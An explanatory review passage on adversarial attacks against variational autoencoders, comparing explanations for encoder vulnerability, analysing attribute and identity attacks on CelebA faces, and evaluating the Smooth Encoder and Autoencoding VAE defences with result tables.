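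This is the most direct support for the diagnosis. But the robustness measure compares reconstructions, and the decoder had also learned from the generated images, so part of the improvement may have come from the decoder. Xiao and colleagues also narrowed the gap without new images, by giving the latent code ten times as many channels, so missing data cannot be the whole explanation.

Generated images also fill only some of the gaps, because they resemble photographs and so lie between the training images. An attacked image is a photograph plus a faint, carefully chosen pattern that no camera would record. Even unlimited real photographs would include almost no such images, so the ELBO would still not constrain the encoder in the directions of these patterns.

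### A steep decoder, or empty regions in the latent space

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) argue in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* that steepness in either the encoder or the decoder can help an attacker. In their example, a VAE with almost no noise can reconstruct its training images perfectly while working like a lookup table, where neighbouring codes stand for unrelated pictures. The encoder's distributions are then narrow spikes, and an attacker can exploit the gaps between them.

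Willetts and colleagues' account is compatible with the argument for a smooth decoder. That argument applies when the encoder adds a reasonable amount of noise, and they describe what happens when it adds too little. Which description fits a particular VAE depends on the standard deviations its encoder has learned. They found that regularising the latent space made attacks harder on three datasets, but this does little to settle the matter because they scored the attacks by how closely the altered image's code matched the target's, which depends only on the encoder.

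Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, argue that VAEs are vulnerable to attack because their codes don't match the prior. The reconstruction and divergence terms conflict, so the codes never fill the prior completely, and some regions of the latent space contain few or no codes. The decoder has had no training in those regions and may produce anything there. On this view, an attack works by moving a code into one of these regions.

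Two experiments support this explanation. The first compared β-VAEs trained with 50 values of β between 0.01 and 10 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. A higher β, which brings the codes closer to the prior, reduced the encoder's stretching in its most sensitive direction. The second experiment used mixup, which blends pairs of training images pixel by pixel. The encoder was trained to give each blended image the matching blend of the two codes, and the decoder was trained to turn that blended code into the blended image. This also reduced the stretching.

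Neither result isolates empty regions as the cause. Raising β changes both the encoder's noise and the match to the prior. Mixup fills empty regions of the latent space, but it also trains the encoder on images between the data points, which should help if the off-data argument is right. In both cases, the researchers measured how steep the encoder was, not whether the attacked codes had landed in an empty region. An empty region can explain why a displaced code decodes badly, but not why a tiny change in the pixels displaced it so far.

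### Telling the causes apart

The three explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when someone attacks a single image.

| Main cause | Movement of the code | Where the code lands | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep encoder, smooth decoder | Large | Among the codes of other training images | A clean picture of something else |
| Steep decoder | Small | Near the original code | A very different picture |
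| Empty regions | Large enough to leave the other codes behind | Far from all training codes | A malformed picture |

Telling them apart would therefore require three measurements on the same attacked image: how far its code moved, how many training codes lie near the new position, and whether the decoder produces a plausible picture from that position.

The existing evidence is incomplete. When Cemgil and colleagues attacked VAEs trained on faces, they found that the reconstructions were "almost always legitimate face images with clearly recognizable features". This fits a steep encoder and a smooth decoder, but the researchers describe the observation as exploratory and judged the pictures by eye. Their attacks were also designed to change the output of an attribute classifier. The untargeted attack of Kos and colleagues, by contrast, rarely produced a reasonable picture, which would be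 expected if the code had landed in an empty region. Which weakness matters may therefore depend on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a convincing picture of another person needs a code in a region that the decoder has learned.

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, measured how well attacked codes account for the original image, given the decoder and the prior. On MNIST, the attacked codes were less probable than the original ones. Khan and Storkey cite this work as showing that attacks move codes into regions of low density. But this density covers only the codes for a single image. A code surrounded by those of another digit would also score badly, so the result does not show that the region is empty.

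Kuzina and colleagues also kept the decoder fixed and used it to search for a better code. This restored most of the lost similarity between reconstructions for coloured digits, but little of it for pictures of clothing. At least for coloured digits, the decoder still worked well when given a suitable code, which suggests that the encoder caused most of the damage.

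## How an attack on one facial attribute lands on a different person

Cemgil and colleagues tested their explanation on photographs of faces by attacking classifiers that each looked for a single attribute, such as baldness. They weren't trying to change the person's identity, but in one of the examples they illustrate, the decoder's output for the altered photograph showed a different person.

### The attribute attack

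They trained the VAE on CelebA without attribute labels, and the 17 linear classifiers on its codes without any attacked images. Each classifier computes a score

s(x) = w · μ(x) + b

where w holds one weight for each entry of the code and b is a constant. It reports the attribute if the score is above zero.

The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, within the attack radius, that moves s(x + δ) to the other side of zero. Each classifier has only two possible answers, so any error gives the attacker the answer they want. For example, the classifier may label a person with a full head of hair "bald", or a bald person "not bald".

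Cemgil and colleagues define the attack for a general norm and use a radius of 0.1. Their later paper on the autoencoding VAE, which follows the same protocol, specifies the maximum norm. Under that norm, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker can change each value by up to about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They ran PGD 10 times on each face, with 100 iterations per run, and counted the face as a failure if any run succeeded. The search uses the slopes of the encoder and the classifier, but not the decoder. Decoding the altered code afterwards shows what kind of face it represents.

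The table gives the results for the ordinary VAE as percentages. The last column comes from the later paper, where the researchers attacked another ordinary VAE with only 20 steps from each of 10 starting points.

| Attribute | Accuracy without attack | Adversarial accuracy, 100 steps | Adversarial accuracy in the later paper, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 97.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Hat | 96.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
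| Moustache | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Necktie | 93.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Blond hair | 92.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Bangs | 90.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| No beard | 86.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Necklace | 86.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Brown hair | 83.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Smiling | 82.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Gender | 81.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Black hair | 79.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Earrings | 79.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Lipstick | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
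| Straight hair | 79.1 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Wavy hair | 71.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The attack made every classifier wrong on practically every face, whereas random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The zero accuracies are unlikely to depend on one unlucky training run or an unusually long search, since the later attack used a fifth of the steps and still left accuracy at 2.3% at most.

The accuracies without attack are less impressive than they look, because few people in CelebA are bald and a classifier that never predicted baldness would also score well above 90%. Since bald people are rare in the dataset, most of the successful attacks on the baldness classifier must have made it predict baldness for someone who had hair. The attacker had to push the codes of those faces to the side of the threshold where few real faces lie.

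### The baldness and moustache examples

For each illustrated attack, the researchers show the original photograph and its reconstruction, the altered photograph and its reconstruction, and the perturbation, so readers can compare the two reconstructions.

In the moustache example, the attack on the ordinary VAE changed the classifier's output, but the perturbation had no visible structure. It did not add a moustache, darken the upper lip, or introduce anything else a person would recognise as evidence of one.

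In the baldness example, Cemgil and colleagues write that the attack seems to exploit the non-smooth encoder by moving the code close to that of "a clearly different person with the desired features". They infer this from the reconstruction, which shows a different person who is bald. A picture of the same person without hair would have produced the same classification.

Their cautious wording suits the evidence. They judged identity by eye and illustrated only a few attacks. They did not report how far the code had moved or which training faces had codes near its new position, so the different person may not be anyone in CelebA. The 0.0% in the table is based on changed labels and does not measure how often the person changed too.

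### Why the person changes along with the attribute

The classifier's score is a single number, while the code has many entries, so an attack on the score does not directly limit how the rest of the code moves. Where the code ends up depends on which movements small changes to the input can produce through the encoder.

For a small perturbation, the movement of the code is approximately Jδ, where J is the matrix of the encoder's slopes at the photograph. The score then changes by w · Jδ. Under a limit on Euclidean length, the most effective perturbation points along Jᵀw, and it moves the code along

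JJᵀw

If the encoder were equally steep in every direction, the code would move along w, the shortest route to the threshold. When some directions are much steeper than others, the code moves mainly along the steep directions that contribute to the score.

Suppose a code has only two entries, and that a pixel change of length 1 can move the first entry by 5 or the second by 1, using separate patterns of pixels. Let the score be 0.6 times the first entry plus 0.8 times the second. The shortest movement of the code that raises the score by 2 is 1.2 in the first entry and 1.6 in the second, which requires a pixel change of length 1.62. The smallest pixel change that raises the score by 2 has length 0.64, and it moves the first entry by 3.11 and the second by 0.17. Almost all the movement is in the first entry, even though the second has more weight in the score. If the first entry also controls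 the shape of the face, the attack changes that shape as well as the label.

The search can also go past the threshold, because PGD keeps pushing the code after the label has changed unless the attacker stops it at the first success.

The classifier's weights, w, may also contribute to the change of identity. A linear classifier learns whatever distinguishes the labelled groups, and bald people in a collection of celebrities are probably older and more often male than the rest. Moving a code along w could therefore change the face's apparent age or sex, even if the encoder's steepness were perfectly uniform. The published examples cannot be used to separate this effect from that of the encoder's steepness.

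The attack produces a convincing face only if the decoder is smooth, and the encoder's noise tends to make the decoder smooth. A code that falls among those of the training images therefore decodes to a plausible face, and the receiver cannot tell from the reconstruction that the code belongs to the wrong photograph.

### How much stretching the attack needs

A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, so shifting each by 0.1 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1 × √12,288 ≈ 11.1. Two codes drawn at random from a 64-dimensional standard Gaussian are typically √(2 × 64) ≈ 11.3 apart. If the encoder roughly preserves distances in the right direction, a perturbation of this size could therefore move one person's code to another's.

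Cemgil and colleagues do not give the size of their face images, so this calculation uses the image size from the running example. It assumes 64 code entries, as in their later paper. It also assumes that the attacker can change every pixel by the full 0.1, although values already close to 0 or 1 leave less room. Finally, it assumes that the stretch persists over the whole distance and points towards the other person's code, not merely away from the original.

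The codes of real faces are probably also closer together than draws from the prior, because the prior's variance covers both the encoder's noise and the spread of its means. If noise makes up half the variance in each entry, two typical means are only 8 apart, and a stretch of about 0.7 is enough.

A factor of 1 is steep compared with how the encoder treats ordinary photographs. If two photographs of different people differ by about 0.3 in a typical pixel value, the photographs are about 33 apart and their codes are about 11 apart, so the encoder shrinks the distance between them to a third. The attacker therefore needs a direction in which the factor is about three times as large as it is between photographs of two real people.

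Changing the label takes much less stretch than reaching another person's code. Suppose the codes follow a standard Gaussian along the direction of w, and the 2% of faces furthest along it count as bald. The threshold is then about 2 from the average face, compared with 11.3 for the code of another person. A stretch of less than 0.2 in the direction of w would be enough to cross it.

The maximum norm makes this easy because tiny effects add up. If 12,288 pixel values each change by 0.1 in the right direction, an average slope of only 0.0016 per pixel value is enough to raise the score by 2. At that slope, changing one value from black to white would hardly affect the score. If the signs were random, the effects would mostly cancel, and the score would typically change by only about 0.02. An attack can therefore determine the answer with a perturbation that has no visible structure.

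The results on faces therefore do not require an encoder with an enormous Lipschitz constant. At a radius of 0.01, the encoder would have to stretch distances by a factor of about 10 for an attack to reach another person's code, so a high success rate at that radius would be much stronger evidence of a steep encoder. The table for faces only covers a radius of 0.1.

Image size may also account for some of the difference between digits and faces. In the later paper, an ordinary VAE trained on coloured digits had an adversarial accuracy of 5.8% for the digit and 19.9% for its colour at the same radius of 0.1. If those images have the usual MNIST size of 28 by 28 pixels, the longest possible perturbation is 4.8, less than half the maximum length in the face example.

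Researchers still classify CelebA attributes from encoder means. *Dataset Pruning from First Principles* (2026) does so for 20 attributes, using 128×128-pixel images and 512-entry codes. The same calculation gives a perturbation of length 22 and a typical distance of 32 between codes, so the encoder would need to stretch the perturbation by a factor of about 1.4 for an attacker to reach another person's code. The effects of larger images and longer codes on this factor largely cancel.

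### Aiming at a chosen person

An attacker who wants the reconstruction to look like a particular person has a harder task. Willetts and colleagues used the latent attack that Tabacof's group had introduced to alter a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman, with a photograph of the magazine editor Anna Wintour as the target. An ordinary VAE's reconstruction of the altered photograph looked substantially like Wintour.

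The targeted attack has to bring every informative entry of the code close to a specified value, whereas the attribute attack only has to move the code past one threshold. The attribute attack can therefore succeed in more ways, but it gives the attacker little control over whose face comes out. It is enough for an attacker who only wants a system to record "no glasses", but impersonating a particular customer would require the targeted attack.

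The targeted attacks of Kos and colleagues on CelebA provide a rough check on the distance calculation. Their perturbations had lengths between 9 and 10, slightly below the attribute attacker's limit of 11.1, although they could change individual pixels by more than 0.1. Their codes had 2,048 entries, and two draws from a standard Gaussian of that size lie about 64 apart. If the codes were spread out like that, the encoder must have stretched distances by a factor of about 7. The true factor was probably lower, because a VAE with codes this large usually leaves some entries unused.

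Aiming at a target image also seems to do less damage to a classifier than attacking the classifier directly, though the datasets and limits differ between the experiments. Willetts and colleagues chose target images with a different label, attacked the code, and then ran a classifier on the resulting codes. With an ordinary VAE, the classifier's accuracy fell from 72% to 15% on house numbers and from 57% to 16% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, so these accuracies are close to the 10% expected from guessing, but the attribute attack reduced accuracy to zero.

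### How a resistant autoencoder can score zero

In 2016, Tabacof's group concluded that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers, and in 2018 Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues still described attacks on autoencoders as hard to perform and assess. Two years later, an ordinary VAE scored 0.0% on 17 tasks. The results differ because the earlier and later studies had different goals, not because the models had become weaker.

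Earlier attackers tried to make the whole reconstruction resemble a chosen image, and the resemblance increased only gradually as they allowed more distortion. An attribute classifier's label changes abruptly at a threshold. In the example above, the label of an average face changes once the code has moved 2 units towards the bald side, which is less than a fifth of the typical distance to another person's code. An encoder could therefore prevent attackers from moving any photograph's code all the way to another person's, yet still fail the attribute test on every photograph.

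When Kos and colleagues attacked a digit classifier, the attack that fooled it often produced reconstructions that did not show the intended digit. Reconstructing an attacked image and encoding it again before classifying it improved the classifier's accuracy by 60% on average, so many of the false labels disappeared after one reconstruction. Cemgil and colleagues did not report this check for faces, so some of their successful attacks may have changed the label without giving the reconstructed face the attribute.

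Their search was also better suited to finding failures, because it could use the whole attack radius without penalty and had ten attempts at each face.

The attribute result matters more for a system that acts on the classifier's answer. In the compression scenario, a receiver looks at the decoded picture, so the quality of the false reconstruction still matters, and the zeros give little information about it. The zeros also depend on how the encoder was trained, since the smooth encoder from the same work did much better on some of the 17 attributes.

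### Later measurements on faces

The closest later measurement concerns groups of people rather than individuals. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, divided CelebA into young men, old men, young women and old women. They drew 60 training images from each group and used the untargeted attack, with a limit on the change to any pixel, against three β-VAEs (β = 1, 5 and 10).

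Separate neural networks then predicted gender and age from the reconstructions. These networks do not take the code as input, so a changed prediction means that the decoded face itself had changed. For the ordinary VAE (β = 1), the percentages of correct predictions were as follows.

| Group | Gender, normal reconstruction | Gender, attacked reconstruction | Age, normal reconstruction | Age, attacked reconstruction |
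|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 95 | 63 | 67 | 45 |
| Old men | 98 | 78 | 97 | 80 |
| Young women | 98 | 73 | 90 | 62 |
| Old women | 87 | 58 | 88 | 72 |

Averaged over the four groups, the gender classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 68%, and the age classifier's from 85% to 65%. The attacks therefore often changed the face's apparent gender or age even though they targeted neither, which supports the idea that personal characteristics can shift as a side effect.

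Age and gender classifiers are a poor measure of identity, because a person can turn into somebody else of the same age and gender. The classifiers also output one of two labels even when the reconstruction is too damaged to show a recognisable person, so some labels may have changed only because the image was ruined. The researchers used visible perturbations because weaker ones left some reconstructions undamaged, which made the groups hard to compare. With 60 images in each group, a difference of a few percentage points between groups could easily be chance.

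With β = 5, the attacked reconstructions were less damaged, and average accuracy for gender under attack rose to 84%. But Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues noticed that the reconstructions of some old women and old men now resembled members of the larger, younger groups. They plotted the codes of a few such cases with the ten nearest codes from each group. An attacked old woman's code lay among those of young women, and attacked old men's codes lay among those of young men or young women.

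These cases seem to resemble the baldness example, in which the displaced code lands among the codes of other people and decodes to a face like theirs. But the researchers selected them because the group had changed, so they don't show how common this is. The researchers also describe the shift of the code as slight. If it was, the decoder must have turned a small movement of the code into a visible change of group, and the encoder would be less responsible for the change. We can't tell how far a code moved from a two-dimensional plot of a high-dimensional space.

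Other work on VAEs usually uses measures that are less specific to identity. In their 2021 and 2022 papers, Kuzina and colleagues scored attacks with a similarity index that compares the structure of two images at several scales. The index would fall if the attack turned one person into another, but also if it blurred the face or changed the background. In the 2022 paper they also used adversarial accuracy, which counts changed labels.

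Running face-recognition software on the reconstructions before and after an attribute attack would measure directly how often the attack changes the person. *Type I Attack for Generative Models* (2020) makes this comparison for the reverse of the usual attack. The researchers changed the input to a CelebA VAE until it was a meaningless image, while keeping the reconstruction almost the same. They then used FaceNet and InsightFace to check whether the reconstructions before and after the change still showed the same person, counting an InsightFace similarity above 0.6 as a match.

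## Training the encoder to be smooth, or correcting its output

If the encoder's steepness is the main reason attacks work, a defender can either retrain the encoder or correct its codes afterwards. In two papers from 2020, Cemgil and colleagues retrained it, adding images that ordinary training leaves out. In 2022, Kuzina and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and used the decoder to correct its codes after an attack.

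### Pulling nearby codes together

The Smooth Encoder (SE) of Cemgil and colleagues adds one altered image for every training image and penalises the encoder when the codes of the two differ. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Take a training image x and use PGD to find the altered image x′, within a chosen radius, whose code distribution is furthest from that of x.
2. Encode both images.
3. Draw a code from the distribution for x, decode it, and compare the result with x, as in ordinary training.
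4. Update both networks to improve the reconstruction, keep both code distributions near the prior, and bring the two distributions closer together.

SE measures the gap between the two code distributions with the Wasserstein distance. Imagine pairing every draw from one distribution with a draw from the other. The squared Wasserstein distance is the average squared distance between partners under the best possible pairing. For the encoder's Gaussians it is a sum over the entries of the code:

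(μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)²

If the attack moves an entry's mean from 0 to 2 and its standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.3, that entry contributes 4 + 0.04 = 4.04.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence would be a riskier choice for this penalty. It measures the gap between means relative to the standard deviation σ, so an encoder could lower the penalty by increasing σ without moving its means closer together. Under the Wasserstein distance, a gap of 2 between the means adds 4 to the penalty regardless of σ. Classifiers that take the code as input use only the mean, so the defender needs to bring the means together.

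Searching for x′ matters more than just adding an extra image. When Cemgil and colleagues chose x′ at random on Color MNIST, a version of MNIST with digits in seven colours, adversarial accuracy improved only a little. Random noise seldom points in a direction that moves the code far, so there is rarely anything for the penalty to correct.

### Why the decoder's objective does not change

To make a classifier robust, researchers often add attacked images to its training data. But a VAE learns to generate images like those it is trained on, so it would learn to generate the attacked images too.

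Cemgil and colleagues avoid this by starting from a model of two images, x and x′, with codes z and z′. A coupling factor makes pairs of distant codes improbable. They then sum over every image that x′ could have been. The decoder's probabilities over all possible images add up to 1, so the term for reconstructing x′ disappears. What remains is

average of log p(x | z) + average of log p(z) + average of log p(z′) − (γ/2) · average of ‖z − z′‖² + H(z, z′)

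The constant γ sets the strength of the coupling. H is the entropy of the pair of codes, which measures how spread out they are. The last two terms together are the negative of a Wasserstein distance with an added term that favors more random pairings. This version of the distance also has an exact formula for Gaussians.

The decoder appears only in the first term, which measures how well it reconstructs the original image from that image's code. For any given encoder, the decoder therefore receives the same training signal as in an ordinary VAE. The trained decoder may still differ, because the encoder is trained differently and so produces different codes.

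### From the penalty to a smaller slope

Cemgil and colleagues argue that the penalty lowers the encoder's local Lipschitz constant. They assume that σ is the same for every image, that PGD finds the worst possible x′, and that this x′ lies at the very edge of the permitted region. With σ constant, the squared Wasserstein distance is just ‖μ(x) − μ(x′)‖². If training keeps the movement of the code below some bound E, then

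‖μ(x) − μ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ ≤ E / ε

and lowering E lowers the stretch.

This bounds the stretch over the full radius, which is weaker than bounding it over every smaller distance too. For example, if the code can move by at most 1 within a radius of 0.1, the stretch over the full radius is at most 10. But the code could move by 0.9 within the first 0.01, which is a stretch of 90.

For an attribute attack, the relevant limit is E, the most the code can move in total. The classifier's score w · μ(x) + b can change by at most ‖w‖ · E, so a face keeps its label if its code is further than E from the threshold. SE can therefore protect faces whose codes are far from the threshold without making the encoder smooth in the strict sense.

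The assumption about PGD is the least secure of the three. If the search stops early, it underestimates how far the code can move, and the penalty then does not act on the worst directions. During training, Cemgil and colleagues could run only 20 steps from a single start, a much weaker search than in their test attacks. Longer searches during training improved adversarial accuracy, and they did not find where the improvement would stop. The argument also covers only the training images, whereas limits built into the network's layers hold for every input.

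### Results on faces

With an ordinary VAE, the attack reduced the accuracy of all 17 CelebA attribute classifiers to 0.0%. With SE, trained and attacked at a radius of 0.1, accuracy under attack varied widely by attribute, at 86.5% for baldness, 33.0% for eyeglasses, 1.1% for smiling and 0.7% for gender. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed.

The illustrated attacks also look different from those on the ordinary VAE. In the moustache example, the perturbation against SE is recognisable as a beard drawn on the face. The attack succeeded, and the reconstruction had a beard and moustache. In the baldness example, the attack on SE failed, although judging by the reconstruction it had moved the hairline back. These are only two selected examples, but in both the attack seems to have had to change the picture in a way related to the attribute, which is how a smoother encoder should behave.

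### The high scores fall on lopsided attributes

The average adversarial accuracy over the 17 tasks is 43%, but a high score is better evidence of a smooth encoder on some tasks than on others. A classifier that ignored the code and always answered "not bald" would be right for 97.8% of the photographs in CelebA. No attack could change its answer, so its adversarial accuracy would also be 97.8%, however steep the encoder was.

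The label frequencies come from *Welcome to CelebA*, in which the blogger Yumi counted the labels of all 202,599 photographs. The table compares them with SE's results. The second column gives the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the more common answer, and the fourth gives the SE classifier's gain over it. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Attribute | Always the common answer | SE without attack | Gain | SE under attack |
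|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 97.8 | 97.4 | −0.4 | 86.5 |
| Moustache | 95.9 | 95.7 | −0.2 | 84.4 |
| Necklace | 87.7 | 88.0 | 0.3 | 78.9 |
| Straight hair | 79.2 | 78.7 | −0.5 | 77.3 |
| Hat | 95.2 | 96.4 | 1.2 | 77.3 |
| Earrings | 81.1 | 81.3 | 0.2 | 55.3 |
| Blond hair | 85.2 | 90.7 | 5.5 | 53.5 |
| Necktie | 92.7 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 51.7 |
| Brown hair | 79.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 41.5 |
| Eyeglasses | 93.5 | 95.7 | 2.2 | 33.0 |
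| Black hair | 76.1 | 81.4 | 5.3 | 31.4 |
| Bangs | 84.8 | 89.6 | 4.8 | 27.0 |
| No beard | 83.5 | 85.3 | 1.8 | 24.3 |
| Wavy hair | 68.0 | 72.8 | 4.8 | 10.2 |
| Smiling | 51.8 | 85.7 | 33.9 | 1.1 |
| Gender | 58.3 | 81.6 | 23.3 | 0.7 |
| Lipstick | 52.8 | 80.3 | 27.5 | 0.6 |

Cemgil and colleagues do not make this comparison, so the following is an inference from the two sets of figures. On the six attributes with the highest adversarial accuracy, the classifier is at most 1.2 points better than a constant answer even without an attack. On smiling, gender and lipstick, which the classifier has clearly learned to read from the code, the attack succeeds on about 99% of the faces. Under attack, a constant answer would be more accurate than the SE classifier on all 17 tasks.

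The label frequencies cover the whole dataset, while the accuracies cover only the test images, so differences of a few tenths of a point between them are not meaningful. The overall pattern is strong enough to hold despite this mismatch.

Only 2.2% of the photographs are labelled bald, so at least 84 of the 86.5 percentage points scored for baldness under attack must come from people who aren't bald. If the classifier got every bald person wrong, the score would fall by at most 2.2 points, so a high score doesn't show that the system still recognises bald people. To test that, researchers would need to report adversarial accuracy separately for people with and without each attribute.

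The ordinary VAE's baldness classifier was also no better than a constant answer, at 97.8% accuracy, yet the attack flipped its answer on every face. SE must have reduced how far the codes moved relative to the threshold, or the attack would have flipped every answer with SE too. The results support the claim that SE makes the encoder less steep, but give little support to the stronger claim that it makes attribute recognition robust.

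A rough calculation suggests that label frequency explains only part of the gap between SE's error rates for baldness and smiling. Suppose that the scores of all faces follow a bell curve and that the classifier is always right without an attack. If 2% of people have an attribute, the threshold lies about 2 standard deviations from the average face. An attack that can shift any score by 0.9 standard deviations then makes about 13% of the answers wrong, close to SE's error rate for baldness. If half of people have the attribute, the threshold lies at the average face, and the same shift makes about 63% wrong. SE's error rate for smiling was 99%, which would take a shift of about 2.5 standard deviations. The remaining gap suggests that the encoder stayed steeper in the directions that reveal a smile.

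Eyeglasses and straight hair fit this reading. Eyeglasses are much rarer than straight hair, yet their adversarial accuracy is 33.0%, against 77.3% for straight hair. The eyeglasses classifier is 2.2 points more accurate than the constant answer, so it detects eyeglasses on at least a third of the people who wear them. The straight-hair classifier is slightly less accurate than the constant answer, so it may be outputting "no" for nearly everyone.

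Classifiers trained directly on CelebA photographs behave similarly. Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, examined which parts of a face a deep network used to predict each of 40 attributes. When one label was much more common than the other, the network predicted the common label mostly from the corners of the picture or from the constant term, which corresponds to b in the linear classifiers. Giving more weight to errors on the rare label during training removed the problem. For baldness, their formula would give each bald person about 44 times the weight of anyone else. Repeating the SE experiment with classifiers trained this way would be a fairer test.

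Errors in the labels add to the difficulty. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) reports that two people checked samples of at least 500 photographs for each value of 12 attributes. They judged 43.4% of the "bald" labels wrong, but only 0.41% of the "not bald" labels. For necklaces, they judged 55.8% of the positive labels wrong, although some of those necklaces may lie outside the cropped pictures they used. A classifier can't learn much from positive labels that are wrong about half the time, so predicting "no" for everyone is close to the best it can do. By contrast, only 4.2% of the "male" labels and 0.18% of the "not male" labels were wrong, and SE gave almost no protection for that attribute.

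Cemgil and colleagues also found that a small fraction of the labels was enough to reach essentially the same adversarial accuracy. Their examples are baldness and moustaches. These attributes are a poor test of how few labels are enough, because both are rare and a classifier needs few examples to learn to predict "no" almost every time.

### Encoding the decoder's own samples

SE runs PGD at every training step and requires the defender to choose the attack radius in advance. In their second paper, Cemgil and colleagues look for extra training images that require neither PGD nor a preset radius. A VAE's decoder can generate any number of images, and the code used to generate each one is known. If the encoder and decoder were consistent, encoding a generated image would recover a code close to the one that produced it.

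An ordinary VAE does not do this reliably, because the ELBO does not measure how the encoder handles the decoder's samples. When Cemgil and colleagues repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit, the picture drifted away from the original.

They contrast this with the linear VAE, whose decoder is g(z) = Wz with noise variance v. Its best encoder maps the image decoded from z to a mean of

(WᵀW + vI)⁻¹ WᵀW z

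With WᵀW = I and v = 0.01, this is 0.99z, so the code comes back almost unchanged.

The Autoencoding VAE (AVAE) trains the encoder to behave in this way. At each step, it encodes a training image x, draws a code z, decodes z into a generated image x̃, and encodes x̃ to obtain a second code z′. The objective for one image is

ELBO(x) + average of log p_ρ(z′ | z) − average of log q(z′ | x̃)

Here p_ρ(z′ | z) is a Gaussian with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ² in each entry. It encourages the encoder to place z′ near z. The last term, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the encoder's distribution for the generated image, and it keeps that distribution from shrinking to a point.

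The coupling ρ sets how closely the codes must agree. At ρ = 0, the second code has no connection with the first, and the new term only pulls it towards the prior. At ρ = 0.975, the value used for the main results on coloured digits, the target has a standard deviation of 0.22, and a single entry that is 1 away from the target's centre adds about 10 to the loss. Adversarial accuracy was highest with ρ close to 1.

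As with SE, the added terms train only the encoder. The procedure treats x̃ as a fixed image, so it doesn't pass gradients back through the decoder that made it. SE fits the same scheme, with the image that PGD finds replacing the generated one.

It isn't obvious why agreement on generated images should stop an attack, since these images don't contain the patterns that attackers add. For a linear encoder μ(x) = Ax and a linear decoder Wz, perfect agreement on noise-free samples requires AW = I. This doesn't limit how steeply the encoder responds to patterns orthogonal to the decoder's outputs. Cemgil and colleagues say that AVAE comes with no formal guarantee, so the case for it rests on experiments. They expect it to help because the exact distribution of codes implied by a good decoder should be robust, and agreement brings the encoder closer to that distribution.

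### AVAE and SE on coloured digits

The main comparison uses Color MNIST, where the ten digits are about equally common. Always guessing the same digit would score only about 10%, so high accuracies are more informative than on faces. Cemgil and colleagues attacked each model with 40 PGD steps from 10 starting points. The table gives the accuracy of a linear digit classifier in per cent, the training time relative to an ordinary VAE, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of the decoder's pictures with those of real ones (lower is better).

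| Method | No attack | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Training time | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 93.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 1 | 12.44 |
| SE trained at 0.1 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 1.8 | 4 | 13.01 |
| SE trained at 0.2 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 4 | 11.72 |
| AVAE | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.8 | 1.5 | 15.46 |
| AVAE and SE at 0.1 combined | 97.4 | 93.6 | 24.5 | 4.7 | 13.90 |
| AVAE applied after training | 94.1 | 72.8 | 20.8 | 1.5 | 12.44 |

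SE works well up to the radius it was trained for but fails beyond it. The model trained at 0.1 falls from 89.6% to 1.8% when the attacker's radius doubles. This fits the penalty, which limits how far the code moves only within the training radius. A defender who can guess the attacker's radius does best with SE, and the model trained at 0.2 kept 87.3%.

AVAE uses no radius or attack in training and needs much less computation than SE. It still nearly matches SE at 0.1 and gets more than half the digits right at 0.2. This accuracy is the more surprising result, because the attacked images look nothing like the decoder's samples. It suggests that gaps between the training images contribute to the encoder's steepness, and that filling them also makes the encoder smoother in directions that the new images don't cover.

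The last row shows a version that needs no training data. It takes a trained VAE, keeps the decoder fixed, and retrains the encoder only on images the decoder generates. This raised adversarial accuracy at a radius of 0.1 from 5.8% to 72.8%. Since the decoder didn't change, the improvement can only have come from the encoder, and this is some of the clearest evidence that the encoder caused the low accuracy.

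AVAE makes the decoder somewhat worse. FID rose from 12.44 to 15.46, while the reconstruction error on test images barely changed, from 1,369 to 1,372. Cemgil and colleagues suspect that the constraints on the encoder leave the decoder with less useful codes. They write that FID increased in all their experiments, but their CelebA table shows it falling slightly, from 99.86 to 97.92, with AVAE alone. It rose to 109.4 only when they combined AVAE with SE.

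These quality figures may also be wrong. Kuzina and colleagues trained their own VAE on Color MNIST and measured a reconstruction error of 261 and an FID of 2.1, several times lower than the published values. They suspected a mistake in both earlier papers and contacted Cemgil's group about it. If the same mistake affected every row, the ranking of the methods could still be right.

### AVAE on faces

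On CelebA, AVAE reached 71.7% for eyeglasses, compared with 33.0% for SE in the earlier paper, but the attack on AVAE was shorter. For a fairer comparison, Cemgil and colleagues trained an SE model with 5 PGD steps and tested it with the same attack as AVAE. That model scored 20.3%. AVAE also took less time to train than SE. It took 2.2 times as long as an ordinary VAE, while SE took 3.1 times as long with 5 steps and 7.8 times as long with 20.

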